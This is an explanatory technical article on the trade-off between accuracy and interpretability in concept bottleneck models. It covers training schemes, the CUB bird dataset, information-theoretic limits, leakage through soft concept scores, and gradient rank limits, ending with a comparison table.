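# The trade-off between capacity and interpretability in concept bottleneck models

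## How a concept bottleneck model works and what the trade-off is

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present in an input such as a photograph. A concept is a human-named property, such as "has a curved beak" for a bird or "has a bone spur" for a knee x-ray. The model then predicts the label from the concept estimates alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues set out the design in its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

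A person can look at the model's list of concepts, see why it gave its answer, and correct any entry that is wrong. But the model may be less accurate than an ordinary network, because it can use only what fits into a short row of numbers with fixed meanings, while an ordinary network can use anything in the picture that helps.

### From photograph to species

The network that Koh and colleagues used for birds receives a photograph as a grid of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, about 268,000 numbers in all. The first part of the model, the concept encoder, turns these into 112 numbers, one per concept, which make up the concept layer. For a photograph of a black-billed cuckoo, the concept layer might contain 0.93 for "black bill", 0.88 for "white belly", 0.81 for "brown wings", 0.02 for "yellow belly", and so on (these scores are invented for illustration).

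The second part, the label predictor, computes a total for each of 200 species by multiplying each score by a weight learned for that species and adding up the products. It then outputs the species with the highest total. This takes 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, few enough to print out. If the encoder had given "black bill" a score of 0.10, the model might have output "yellow-billed cuckoo", and a birder could have traced the mistake to that one score.

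The input is *x*, the label is *y*, and the list of *k* annotated concepts is *c*. The encoder *g* maps *x* to *k* predicted concepts, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and the label predictor *f* maps those to a predicted label, *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). Because *f* takes only *ĉ* as input, *x* can affect the predicted label only through the predicted concepts. Task accuracy is how often *ŷ* is correct, and concept accuracy is how often the entries of *ĉ* are correct.

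Koh and colleagues build such a model by resizing one layer of an existing network to *k* units and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its own concept. The photographs therefore need concept labels during training, but not when the model is used later. The encoder stays as opaque as any other deep network, so the model can be inspected only from the concept layer onwards. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, calls this selective interpretability.

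### Three ways to train it

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. Two losses matter here. Write *L*(*ŷ*, *y*) for the task loss, the error in the label, and *M*(*ĉ*, *c*) for the concept loss, the mismatch between predicted and annotated concepts added up over all *k* of them. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the two, each summed over the training examples:

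| Training | The encoder *g* minimises | The label predictor *f* minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | *M*(*g*(*x*), *c*) | *L*(*f*(*c*), *y*) |
| Sequential | *M*(*g*(*x*), *c*) | *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), with *g* already fixed |
| Joint | *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*M*(*g*(*x*), *c*) | the same sum, at the same time |

Under independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts, but in use it receives the encoder's imperfect estimates. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training the predictor on those estimates, so it can give little weight to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong. In both cases, the species label has no influence on the encoder. In joint training, the label error passes back through the concept layer to the encoder, so the concept scores can drift towards any features that separate one species from another. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues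 (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these features need not be evidence for the concept.

The weight λ sets how much the concepts count in joint training. Joint training approaches ordinary network training as λ approaches zero, and sequential training as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. This was 0.01 for birds and 1 for their other task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale from ten clinical signs. The value for birds multiplies each of 112 concept terms, so together the concepts weigh slightly more than the species (1.12 against 1). On the x-rays, 0.01 was too low. The scores matched their concepts so poorly that replacing them with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate.

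### Hard concepts, soft concepts and corrections

A concept bottleneck model can pass hard or soft concepts to its label predictor. A hard concept is either 0 or 1, such as 1 if a bird's bill is black and 0 if it is not. A soft concept is a continuous score, either a probability between 0 and 1 or a logit, the unbounded number that the sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts to a probability. In Koh and colleagues' bird models, independent training fits the label predictor to hard concepts, while sequential and joint training connect it to the logits.

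Soft scores can describe a photograph more accurately than hard ones. If a leaf covers half the bill, for example, 0.6 is a better score than 1. But the difference between 0.93 and 0.81 can also carry information unrelated to bills, and a label predictor trained on such scores will use that information if it improves predictions. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the continuous scores as a high-bandwidth channel that raises accuracy but also lets this extra information through, which the field calls leakage.

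The form of the scores also affects how a person can correct them. If a shadow on the cuckoo's bill caused the encoder's score of 0.10, a birder who can see the bill can intervene by setting the concept to 1. After this correction, called an intervention, the label predictor recomputes its totals and the predicted species changes, without retraining. Logits have no natural value for "true", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They also corrected bird concepts in groups, reasoning that someone who reports a wing's colour settles every wing-colour concept at once.

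Koh and colleagues used the dataset's labels in place of a person's corrections. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On the bird images, accuracy rose little until they had corrected several groups of concepts, partly because they picked the groups at random. Independently trained models benefited most from corrections, as one would expect, since their label predictors had learned from true concepts. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulation assumes that every correction is right, and real experts make mistakes.

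According to Knab and colleagues, people want the concept layer to explain single decisions, let them intervene, and make debugging easier, because a wrong answer comes either from a misjudged concept or from a bad inference over correct ones. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, adds that people can intervene to supply new information as well as to correct mistakes. For example, a radiologist who already knows of a bone spur can enter that fact before the model has processed the x-ray. He also treats interventions as a test of the explanation. If the predicted label does not improve as a person fills in more true concepts, the label predictor is not using them as the experts who annotated them would.

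### The bird dataset

Most of the evidence on these models comes from one collection of photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe gathering 11,788 pictures of 200 species from Flickr, about 60 for most species. They took 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups from an online bird identification tool (belly colour alone has 15 options) and paid crowd workers to mark them on every picture. Their baseline identified the right species in 10.3% of the uncropped photographs. Modern networks do far better, but Caltech, which hosts the data, warns that some of the pictures also appear in ImageNet, the collection most image networks are first trained on. That overlap may contribute to high scores on CUB, whether or not a model has a concept layer.

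Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels too noisy to use directly. A single non-expert had labeled each picture, and one worker might call a belly red while another would call it rufous. So they took a majority vote within each species. For example, if workers had marked black wings on more than half of the crows, they labeled every crow as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. This left 112 concepts, and nearly all later work on CUB uses this version of the labels.

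The majority vote gives all photographs of a species the same 112 labels, even a photograph in which the wings are out of sight. Saralajew and colleagues compared these class-level labels with the workers' original marks and found that the two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the marks of which the workers were certain raised the figure to about 84%, so careless guessing explains little of the gap. Some of the gap comes from parts hidden by pose or foliage, and some from differences between males and females or between plumages, which a majority vote erases. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked the concept as present but the species label was "absent".

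Each species in CUB also has a unique list of 112 concept labels, so the true labels are enough to identify the species. This makes the concepts formally complete, meaning that they contain everything in the input that helps to predict the species. It also means that a model that recognised the cuckoo by any means could output the labels for that species and reach perfect concept accuracy without using the bill. Because the labels are assigned to whole species, they do not show whether the attributes visible in a given photograph are enough to identify the bird. The knee x-rays do not have this defect, because radiologists assessed each one separately.

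### Why the layer might cost accuracy

Classifiers that use named properties are older than deep learning. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 detectors for traits such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", then a final classifier that compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. It was right 83.62% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark, and beat every earlier method. In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used 85 attributes of 50 kinds of animal to recognise kinds for which their system had no training pictures. End-to-end networks, which learn their own features from the label, later replaced these methods. Taigman (2014), in *DeepFace*, reported 97.35%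 on the same face benchmark. That network was trained on four million photographs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using named traits, but such results left the impression that using concepts reduces accuracy.

Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 by using a modern neural network to predict the concepts. Their models performed almost as well as ordinary networks on bird images and at least as well on x-rays. Knab and colleagues' survey includes two papers on these models from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

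The impression of a trade-off has persisted since concept bottleneck models were revived. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) note that these models often perform worse than a plain linear classifier trained on the same image features. They attribute this to the requirement that every prediction pass through the concept layer. This identifies where the loss occurs but not why. At least three mechanisms could cause it, and they call for different remedies.

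One cause of the accuracy gap is missing information. Two sparrows may match on every listed attribute but differ in a stripe that isn't on the list. In Espinosa Zarlenga's example, a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to classify an animal as a reptile. To avoid this problem, *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*), the information that the input *X* still holds about the label *Y* once the concepts *C* are known, should be close to zero. When it is well above zero, no training method can make up for the missing information as long as each score encodes only the concept it is named for. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, describe a practical variant in which a concept chosen in advance may be informative but impossible to learn from the available images. If missing information is the main cause, better concepts or more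 of them should close the gap.

The concepts could also be sufficient but the model poorly trained. A deep network learns by passing its output error backwards through the layers as gradients, which determine how each weight changes. In independent and sequential training, the encoder gets no gradient from the label. In joint training, the label's gradient reaches the encoder through *k* units and perhaps a sigmoid, which is nearly flat at both ends, so little of the gradient passes through when a score is close to 0 or 1. When Koh and colleagues fed their joint bird model's label predictor sigmoid outputs instead of logits, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, and they suspected that the squashing made optimisation harder. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a similar effect on a synthetic task, where the sigmoid bent the boundary between the classes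 into a shape that was harder to learn. Neither result measures gradients, but if weak gradients are the cause, changing the activation function or training scheme should help even with the same concepts.

The remaining possible cause of the accuracy loss is the requirement that each unit match a named concept. A layer of 112 unconstrained units can represent whatever best separates the species, and one unit may respond to a blend of shape, posture and colour that has no English name. Kumar and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in 2009, when detectors that scored how closely part of a face resembled that of a reference person, without naming the trait, did slightly better than the named attributes, at 84.14%. Named concepts can also overlap, as "black" and "dark" do, and then two units carry little more information than one. If this explanation is right, the same narrow layer would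 reduce accuracy less, or not at all, without the names. Koh and colleagues built the control needed to test this, a network with the same *k*-unit layer and no concept loss, along with a version that has no narrow layer.

*Clarity* (2026) offers some support for this third explanation. It shows that recent models can reach high accuracy while their units depart from the concepts they are supposed to represent. It also notes that, from about 2013, attribute-based classifiers similarly became more accurate on the task as they became less accurate on the attributes. However, the pattern is nearly as consistent with missing information, because a unit that has departed from its concept may be carrying information that the concept list omits.

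## Information theory: how much a layer of concepts can carry

Information theory can measure, in bits, how much information about the label a list of concepts leaves out. This loss sets a minimum error rate for any label predictor, but the minimum is strict only if the predictor receives the true concepts and nothing else. Many trained models instead give it soft scores, which can carry far more information.

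### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of the label, *H*(*Y*), measures how uncertain someone is about the label before seeing anything:

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

The sum runs over the classes, and *p*(*y*) is the frequency of class *y*. With *M* equally frequent classes, the entropy is log₂ *M* bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the class if each question halves the candidates. For 200 bird species, that is 7.64 bits.

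The conditional entropy *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the concepts. The mutual information between label and concepts is the difference between the two:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

The mutual information between the concepts and the label is the amount by which knowing the concepts reduces uncertainty about the label. If half of the species always have a black bill and the other half never do, "black bill" supplies one bit. If only a quarter of them have one, it supplies 0.81 bits, because the answer is usually "no", which rules out only a quarter of the species. A second concept that always agrees with the first adds no information.

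The information missing from a concept list *C* is the amount by which uncertainty about the label *Y* falls when the input *X* is also known: *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*).

### What a faithful model gives up

Take a model that gets every concept right and passes on only those values. The chain rule of mutual information counts what the photograph and the concepts jointly reveal about the label, and it gives the same total in either order:

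*I*(*Y*; *X*) + *I*(*Y*; *C* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *C*) + *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

If the photograph settles every concept, the concepts add nothing to it and *I*(*Y*; *C* | *X*) is zero. What remains is

*I*(*Y*; *C*) = *I*(*Y*; *X*) − *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

So the faithful model loses exactly *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) bits of the photograph's information about the label. No label predictor, however large, can recover them. According to the data-processing inequality, computing one quantity from another never adds information about a third, so a prediction that depends only on *C* contains at most *I*(*Y*; *C*) bits about the label.

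A set of concepts is complete when *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is zero. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) express the same condition as *p*(*y* | *c*) = *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*), meaning that once the concepts are known, the input gives no further information about the label. They add that real tasks usually violate this condition. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees, arguing that annotation is expensive and that nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need.

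A proof in Espinosa Zarlenga's paper relates the missing information to the training loss. The lowest cross-entropy (the standard classification loss) that any predictor can reach from the true concepts is *H*(*Y* | *C*). If the model also has a side channel that passes on a residual *R*, extra numbers computed from the photograph, the lowest loss becomes *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*). The concept list fixes the first term, so training can lower this minimum only by increasing the second. By the data-processing inequality, the second term cannot exceed *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*), which is also the extra loss from predicting with the concepts alone. The proof assumes a label predictor flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

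Completeness does not guarantee accuracy, because a model has to estimate the concepts from the photograph. CUB's species-level labels can include details the photograph lacks, such as the colour of a hidden wing, and *I*(*Y*; *C* | *X*) is then above zero. Koh and colleagues' independently trained bird model got 3.4% of concepts wrong, or about four of the 112 in an average photograph, so its label predictor had less information than the true concept labels contain.

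An accuracy gap does not measure how incomplete a concept list is. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models whose concepts come from automated pipelines still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and he infers that their concepts lack information present in the images. He may well be right, but poor training or a badly fitting layer would produce the same gap. Separating these causes requires estimating *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) directly or comparing models that differ in only one respect.

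### From missing bits to a minimum error rate

Fano's inequality turns the remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. Let ε be the share of predictions that are wrong, and imagine someone who sees the model's answer and wants to know the true class. Finding out whether the answer is right takes at most *h*(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits. If it is right, nothing more is needed. If it is wrong, *M* − 1 classes remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(*M* − 1) bits. Hence

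*H*(*Y* | *C*) ≤ *h*(ε) + ε log₂(*M* − 1)

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses the same argument to derive an upper bound on the accuracy of language models on questions that take several steps of reasoning.

If the photograph determines the species, *H*(*Y* | *C*) equals the missing information *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*), and solving for ε gives the smallest possible error. With 200 equally frequent species, the error rate is at least 8% when one bit is missing, 17% when two are missing, and 28% when three are missing.

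The true error can be much higher than Fano's lower bound. Suppose the concepts narrow every photograph down to two equally likely species. One bit is missing, as before, but the model can only guess between the two and is wrong half the time. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an exact account of this gap. The bound is tight when the error rate is the same for every answer and the mistakes spread evenly over all the other classes. In the two-species example, every mistake falls on a single lookalike, which is as uneven as possible. Real bird classification is closer to this example than to the even case, since a model that confuses two sparrows rarely confuses either with a pelican. For fine-grained tasks, Fano's inequality therefore gives a valid minimum for the error but a poor estimate of it.

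### Six concepts are too few, and 112 are plenty

Counting gives a sharper limit when the concept layer is very narrow. Suppose a label combines eight independent yes-or-no traits, each present half the time, which makes 2⁸ = 256 equally frequent classes. If the concept layer includes only six of these traits as binary concepts, it has 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. The label predictor outputs one class for each combination, so it can get at most 64 of the 256 classes right, and its accuracy cannot exceed 25%.

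The missing information leads to the same figure. The two unnamed traits carry one bit each, so every combination of the six concepts leaves four equally likely classes, and a guess is right one time in four. For the same two bits, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of only 17%, while the true minimum is 75%. The bound is loose because it does not use the fact that the layer has only 64 states. Naming a seventh trait would raise the accuracy ceiling to 50%, and naming the eighth as well would remove it. If some classes were more common than others, the ceiling from counting would be the combined share of the 64 most common classes. A later section describes an experiment with six concepts on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where this kind of limit matters.

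The 112 binary concepts in CUB have 2¹¹² possible combinations, about 5 × 10³³, but only 200 occur, one for each species, because each species has its own fixed list of labels. Together, the concepts therefore contain exactly as much information as the species name, 7.64 bits. Eight well-chosen yes-or-no properties would be enough to give each species its own code.

The width of the layer therefore cannot explain a loss of accuracy on CUB, but the information the concepts record can. Species-level labels contain all the information needed to identify the species. When Saralajew and colleagues instead gave classifiers the crowd workers' marks for each photograph, with the same 112 concepts and the same number of units, the best classifier identified only about 37% of the birds. Adding units would not help such a classifier unless they recorded new information.

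### Why soft scores escape the ceiling

The counting argument relies on each unit having two states, but a soft score can have as many states as its precision allows. For example, an encoder could output 0.9001 for "black bill" on species 1, 0.9002 on species 2, and so on up to 0.9200 on species 200. Every score would correctly indicate a black bill, and the last digits would identify the species.

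Almudévar and colleagues trace this to the concept loss, which rewards a unit for containing everything about its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. They point out that, in the worst case, one unit could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly. The name "bottleneck" is then misleading, because having few units does not limit the information that can pass through the layer.

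A linear label predictor can decode such a scheme from two numbers, even though it only multiplies and adds. For example, the 200 species can be spaced around a circle, with species *y* at angle θ*ᵧ* given the weights (cos θ*ᵧ*, sin θ*ᵧ*). If the encoder outputs the logits *r* cos θ and *r* sin θ, the total for species *y* is *r* cos(θ − θ*ᵧ*). This total is highest for the species whose angle is nearest to θ, so the encoder can make any species rank first by choosing θ.

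The two logits can also be correct as concepts. A positive logit means "present", so each species only has to be in the quarter of the circle that matches its two concept values. Both concept accuracy and task accuracy could then be perfect, although two hard concepts would limit the model to four species out of 200, or 2%. If the predictor can also add a constant for each class, a single number *z* is enough to identify the species. When species number *y* gets the total 2*yz* − *y*², the species whose number is closest to *z* always has the highest total.

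*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) recounts a general result by Demeter and colleagues that, without added constants, a class can never rank first if its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them. This never happens when the weight vectors are points on a circle. Demeter and colleagues also found that the problem began to fade in language models as the weight vectors grew to 200 dimensions.

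These constructions are possible, but training won't necessarily find them. With 200 species evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours are 1.8 degrees apart and the winning species' total is only 0.05% above the next, so a small error in either score changes the answer. A layer of 112 logits has far more room, so a model can spread the extra information over many units in ways that are less sensitive to small errors.

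Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show leakage in a small synthetic task. The models learned two binary concepts and a label that is "yes" if at least one of them is present. In a hard model, most scores for the first concept clustered near 0 and 1, as they should. In a jointly trained soft model, the scores also varied with the second concept and the label. When the weight on the concept loss was only 0.01, the distribution of scores looked more like the label's than the concept's.

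Parisini and colleagues say a unit leaks when it has more mutual information with the label than its true concept has. If each of the two concepts in their task were present half the time, independently of the other, the first would provide 0.31 bits about the label. The label's entropy is 0.81 bits, so a leaking score could provide up to half a bit too much. This is possible even though the two concepts together determine the label completely, so leakage alone is not evidence that concepts are missing.

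Researchers disagree about how much leakage hard concepts prevent. Parisini and colleagues argue that hard models cannot leak by definition, since the encoder is trained without the label and passes on only zeros and ones. Saralajew and colleagues reply that under species-level labels a hard concept vector can still identify the species, so making the scores discrete does not remove that information. Both points hold, because rounding limits how many bits get through but does not ensure that the bits come from the bill or the wing. The limit matters a great deal in the example with six concepts, but hardly at all with 112 concepts and 200 species.

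Almudévar and colleagues propose restoring the limit without rounding. For each unit, they add a training penalty on *I*(*Z*; *X* | *C*), where *Z* is the unit's score and *C* its concept, so that the score contains no information about the photograph beyond the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to pulling the score towards +3 or −3 and adding random noise, which blurs any fine digits. A model that reduced the penalty to zero would be faithful in the sense defined above, and would again lose all of *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*).

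### When a narrow layer helps

Discarding information can also improve predictions if the layer discards mostly noise. Koh and colleagues found that their x-ray models did slightly better than ordinary networks, and they analysed a linear regression case as a step towards explaining such results. The input has *d* normally distributed coordinates. Each of *k* concepts is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance σ²_C, and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ²_Y.

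The ordinary model fits the label directly to the inputs. The concept model, trained independently, fits the concepts to the inputs on one dataset and the label to the concepts on another, then chains the two. Excess error is the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training points *n* in each dataset grows, the ratio of the excess errors obeys

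excess error of concept model / excess error of ordinary model ≤ ((*k*/*d*) σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C)

The formula follows from the rule of thumb that the excess error of a least-squares fit is about the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by *n*. The ordinary model fits *d* coefficients against both kinds of noise, which gives *d*(σ²_C + σ²_Y)/*n*. The concept model fits *d* coefficients against the concept noise but only *k* against the label noise, which gives at most (*d*σ²_C + *k*σ²_Y)/*n*. Dividing one by the other gives the bound.

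With 1,000 inputs and a label noise variance of 1, the bound takes these values:

| Concept noise variance | 10 concepts | 100 concepts | 1,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Ten cleanly annotated concepts cut the excess error to a tenth. The gain nearly disappears if the annotations are much noisier than the label. A layer as wide as the input has no guaranteed gain.

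The assumptions favour the concept model. The label depends on the input only through the concepts, so they contain all the input's information about the label, and the ratio cannot exceed 1 as long as there are no more concepts than inputs. All the relationships are linear, and the proof assumes the concepts' weight vectors have unit length and are at right angles to each other. The concept model is also trained on two datasets of *n* points, while the ordinary model is trained on only one. If the second dataset included inputs, training an ordinary model on both would halve its excess error, and the concept model's advantage with ten concepts in the middle row of the table would disappear.

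If the concepts miss some information about the label, a narrow concept layer can improve accuracy on a small dataset but reduce it on a large one. Suppose there are ten concepts with noise variance 0.1, and the label also has a component with variance 0.01 that the concepts do not capture. With *n* training points, the ordinary model's excess error is about 1,100/*n*. The concept model's is at most about 110/*n* + 0.01, and the 0.01 does not shrink as *n* grows. The concept model is more accurate up to roughly 100,000 training points, and the ordinary model overtakes it with enough data beyond that.

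Another calculation for linear networks seems to give the opposite result. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, derive the error of a jointly trained concept model under Bayesian learning, which averages over all plausible weights. With *d* inputs, *k* concepts, *m* outputs and *n* training examples, the error approaches (*m* + *d*)*k*/2 divided by *n*, so it is proportional to the number of concepts. For 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and one output, the coefficient of 1/*n* is 5,005, compared with 500 for plain regression on the same inputs.

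The larger figure, however, counts errors in the ten concepts as well as in the label, so the two are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison is with Hayashi and Sawada's multitask network, which predicts both the concepts and the label from a shared hidden layer. With ten hidden units and ten unrelated concepts, their formula also gives 5,005 for this network, so predicting the label from the concepts does not raise the figure.

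The coefficients differ when the concepts overlap. If the ten concepts were combinations of five underlying properties, the multitask network's coefficient would fall to 2,530, because its hidden units could learn the five properties once and share them. The concept model's would stay near 5,000, because each unit has to learn its own concept separately. In theory, tying units to named concepts wastes capacity in this case. As before, though, the error combines concepts and label, and the label's share may be small.

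In *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, Hayashi and Sawada (2024) take their earlier result to mean that the concept layer makes a network generalise worse. They prove that, in linear networks, leaving some units without concept labels reduces the generalisation error. The same caution applies, because a network with fewer annotated concepts also has fewer concept values to get wrong.

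## Gradients: what training signal passes back through the layer

Even when the concepts contain everything needed to predict the label, the network still has to learn to use them. In joint training, the gradient from the label loss must pass back through the concept layer to reach the encoder. This gradient can weaken or become distorted if the layer has fewer units than there are classes, if a sigmoid or a threshold flattens the scores, or if the concept loss pushes the same scores in the opposite direction.

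### From the species back to the encoder

In Koh and colleagues' bird model, the softmax function converts the label predictor's totals for the 200 species into probabilities that add up to 1. With cross-entropy as the task loss, the gradient for each total is the predicted probability of that species, minus 1 if the species is the right one. Call these 200 errors δ, and let *w*ₘⱼ be the weight that connects concept *j* to species *m*. The gradient for concept score *j* is then

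∂*L*/∂*ĉ*ⱼ = Σₘ *w*ₘⱼ δₘ

Suppose that, for a photograph of a black-billed cuckoo, the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the correct species and 0.7 to the yellow-billed cuckoo. The errors are −0.7 and +0.7, and zero for every other species. If "black bill" has a weight of 2 for the black-billed cuckoo and −1 for the yellow-billed one, the gradient with respect to its score is 2 × (−0.7) + (−1) × 0.7 = −2.1. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score for "black bill" on this photograph.

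For each encoder weight, backpropagation then multiplies each of the 112 gradients by the derivative of its score with respect to that weight and adds up the products, and these sums are the only training signal the encoder receives from the label.

In sequential and independent training, the concept predictor receives no gradient from the task loss. In Koh and colleagues' comparison, sequential training matched joint training on knee x-rays but did worse on birds. The difference on birds does not isolate the value of the gradient, because joint training also allows the concept scores to carry information beyond their concepts.

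### Fewer units than classes

For a batch of photographs, the errors form a matrix *E* with one row per photograph and one column per species. The gradient at the concept layer is *EW*, where *W* holds the label predictor's weights. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, and it can't exceed the number of columns. *EW* has *k* columns, one per concept, so its rank is at most *k*. *E* can have a rank of 199, because each photograph's errors across the 200 species sum to zero. With 112 concepts, at least 87 independent patterns of error therefore contribute nothing to the gradient at the concept layer.

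As an extreme example, if two species had the same weight on every concept, the errors from mistaking one for the other would cancel exactly, and the encoder would get no signal from the mistake. Inception-v3, the network that Koh and colleagues adapted, normally ends in 2,048 features, which is enough to pass back all 199 directions.

The part of the training signal that vanishes corresponds to changes in the totals that no change in the 112 scores could produce with the current weights, so the encoder loses no correction it could have made. But each training step may move the totals in a worse direction than the one indicated by the errors, which would slow learning.

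The x-ray model does not have this problem because it has ten concepts and only one output. Its error therefore has only one direction, which ten units can easily pass back.

### The output layer of language models

The most detailed study of this compression is about language models. Their final layer uses a hidden state of *D* numbers to compute a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary of size *V*. *V* is typically in the tens of thousands or more, and *D* in the hundreds or thousands. Earlier work treated this gap between *D* and *V* as a limit on what the model can express. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that it also limits how well the model learns. They prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, using points on a circle as in the construction for two logits described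 earlier.

Their rank argument uses a matrix of totals with one row for each context (a stretch of preceding text). A training step changes this matrix by updating the hidden states and the output weights. To first order, each of these two updates changes the matrix by a term of rank at most *D*, so the total change has rank at most 2*D*.

The ideal change follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the totals, and its rank is much higher. Godey and Artzi show this using contexts with only one observed continuation, such as "down-to-" followed by "earth". They pick one context for each token that appears as such a continuation and keep only the columns for those tokens. In the resulting square table, each row has a negative entry for the token that followed and positive entries everywhere else. The negative entry outweighs the positive ones combined, so the rows are linearly independent.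 If the table covers the whole vocabulary, each row sums to zero and the rank is *V* − 1. Whenever the rank exceeds 2*D*, no training step can match the ideal direction. They also prove that small batches do not remove the problem near the end of training.

This proves that some signal is lost but not that the loss is large, since the missing directions might hardly matter. In one model with a billion parameters, fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70% of the gradient. An output layer that preserved those directions could therefore keep much of the gradient, but in trained GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, Godey and Artzi found that the discarded part had 95–99% of the length of the full gradient.

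The surviving part of the gradient is longer than the percentage lost suggests, because it is at right angles to the discarded part. By Pythagoras' theorem, if the discarded part has 95% of the full gradient's length, the surviving part has 31%, and a loss of 99% leaves 14%. These lengths agree with the measured cosine between the surviving part and the full gradient, which is mostly 0.1 to 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

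The surviving signal also reinforces wrong tokens. When the correct continuation of "John" was "Wayne", the gradient in GPT-2 models also reinforced "Rooney", "Bruce" and "Detroit", which have other links to the name Wayne.

To test how the output layer's rank affects training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. The models had the same body, with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, but their output layers ranged in rank from 32 to 4,096. The rank 4,096 model reached the rank 32 model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about one-sixteenth as many. Average scores on six benchmarks rose from 42.0 at rank 32 to 49.1 at rank 256 and 50.8 at rank 4,096, so most of the gain came between ranks 32 and 256.

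A low-rank output layer also restricts the probabilities a model can express, so the 16-fold difference combines both effects. To separate them, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A model with a hidden state of 576 numbers can represent this rule for a vocabulary of any size. In training, it learned the rule with 16,384 symbols but made mistakes with 32,768. With 131,072, no learning rate they tried worked properly.

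The amount of training data in this experiment stayed fixed as the vocabulary grew. With the smallest vocabulary, of 1,024 symbols, each symbol appeared in 625 sequences. With the largest, each symbol occurred about 300 times, but in only about five sequences. Appearing in so few sequences might explain some of the failure. Varying the width while holding the vocabulary constant would have been a cleaner test.

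Godey and Artzi tried three remedies: pushing the output weights towards right angles, penalising misaligned updates, and sending errors back through random weights. All three slowed training. A more elaborate output layer does not remove the limit either, because each hidden state receives only *D* numbers.

### How much of this applies to concepts

Godey and Artzi did not train concept bottleneck models, so applying their result to these models is an inference. But the algebra applies directly, so a concept layer compresses the error whenever *k* is smaller than the number of classes minus one. Their proof fits bird classification particularly well, because every photograph has exactly one correct species, just as their chosen contexts have one continuation.

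The severity does not carry over, because it depends on how many classes there are per unit. If the layer's weights pointed in random directions, it would keep about *k*/(*M* − 1) of the squared length of the error for *M* classes. The square root gives the share of the length:

| Model | Units | Classes | Share of the error's length that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 112 | 200 | 0.75 |
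| Celebrity faces with six concepts | 6 | 256 | 0.15 |
| Language model, rank 4,096 | 4,096 | 49,152 | 0.29 |
| Language model, rank 32 | 32 | 49,152 | 0.03 |

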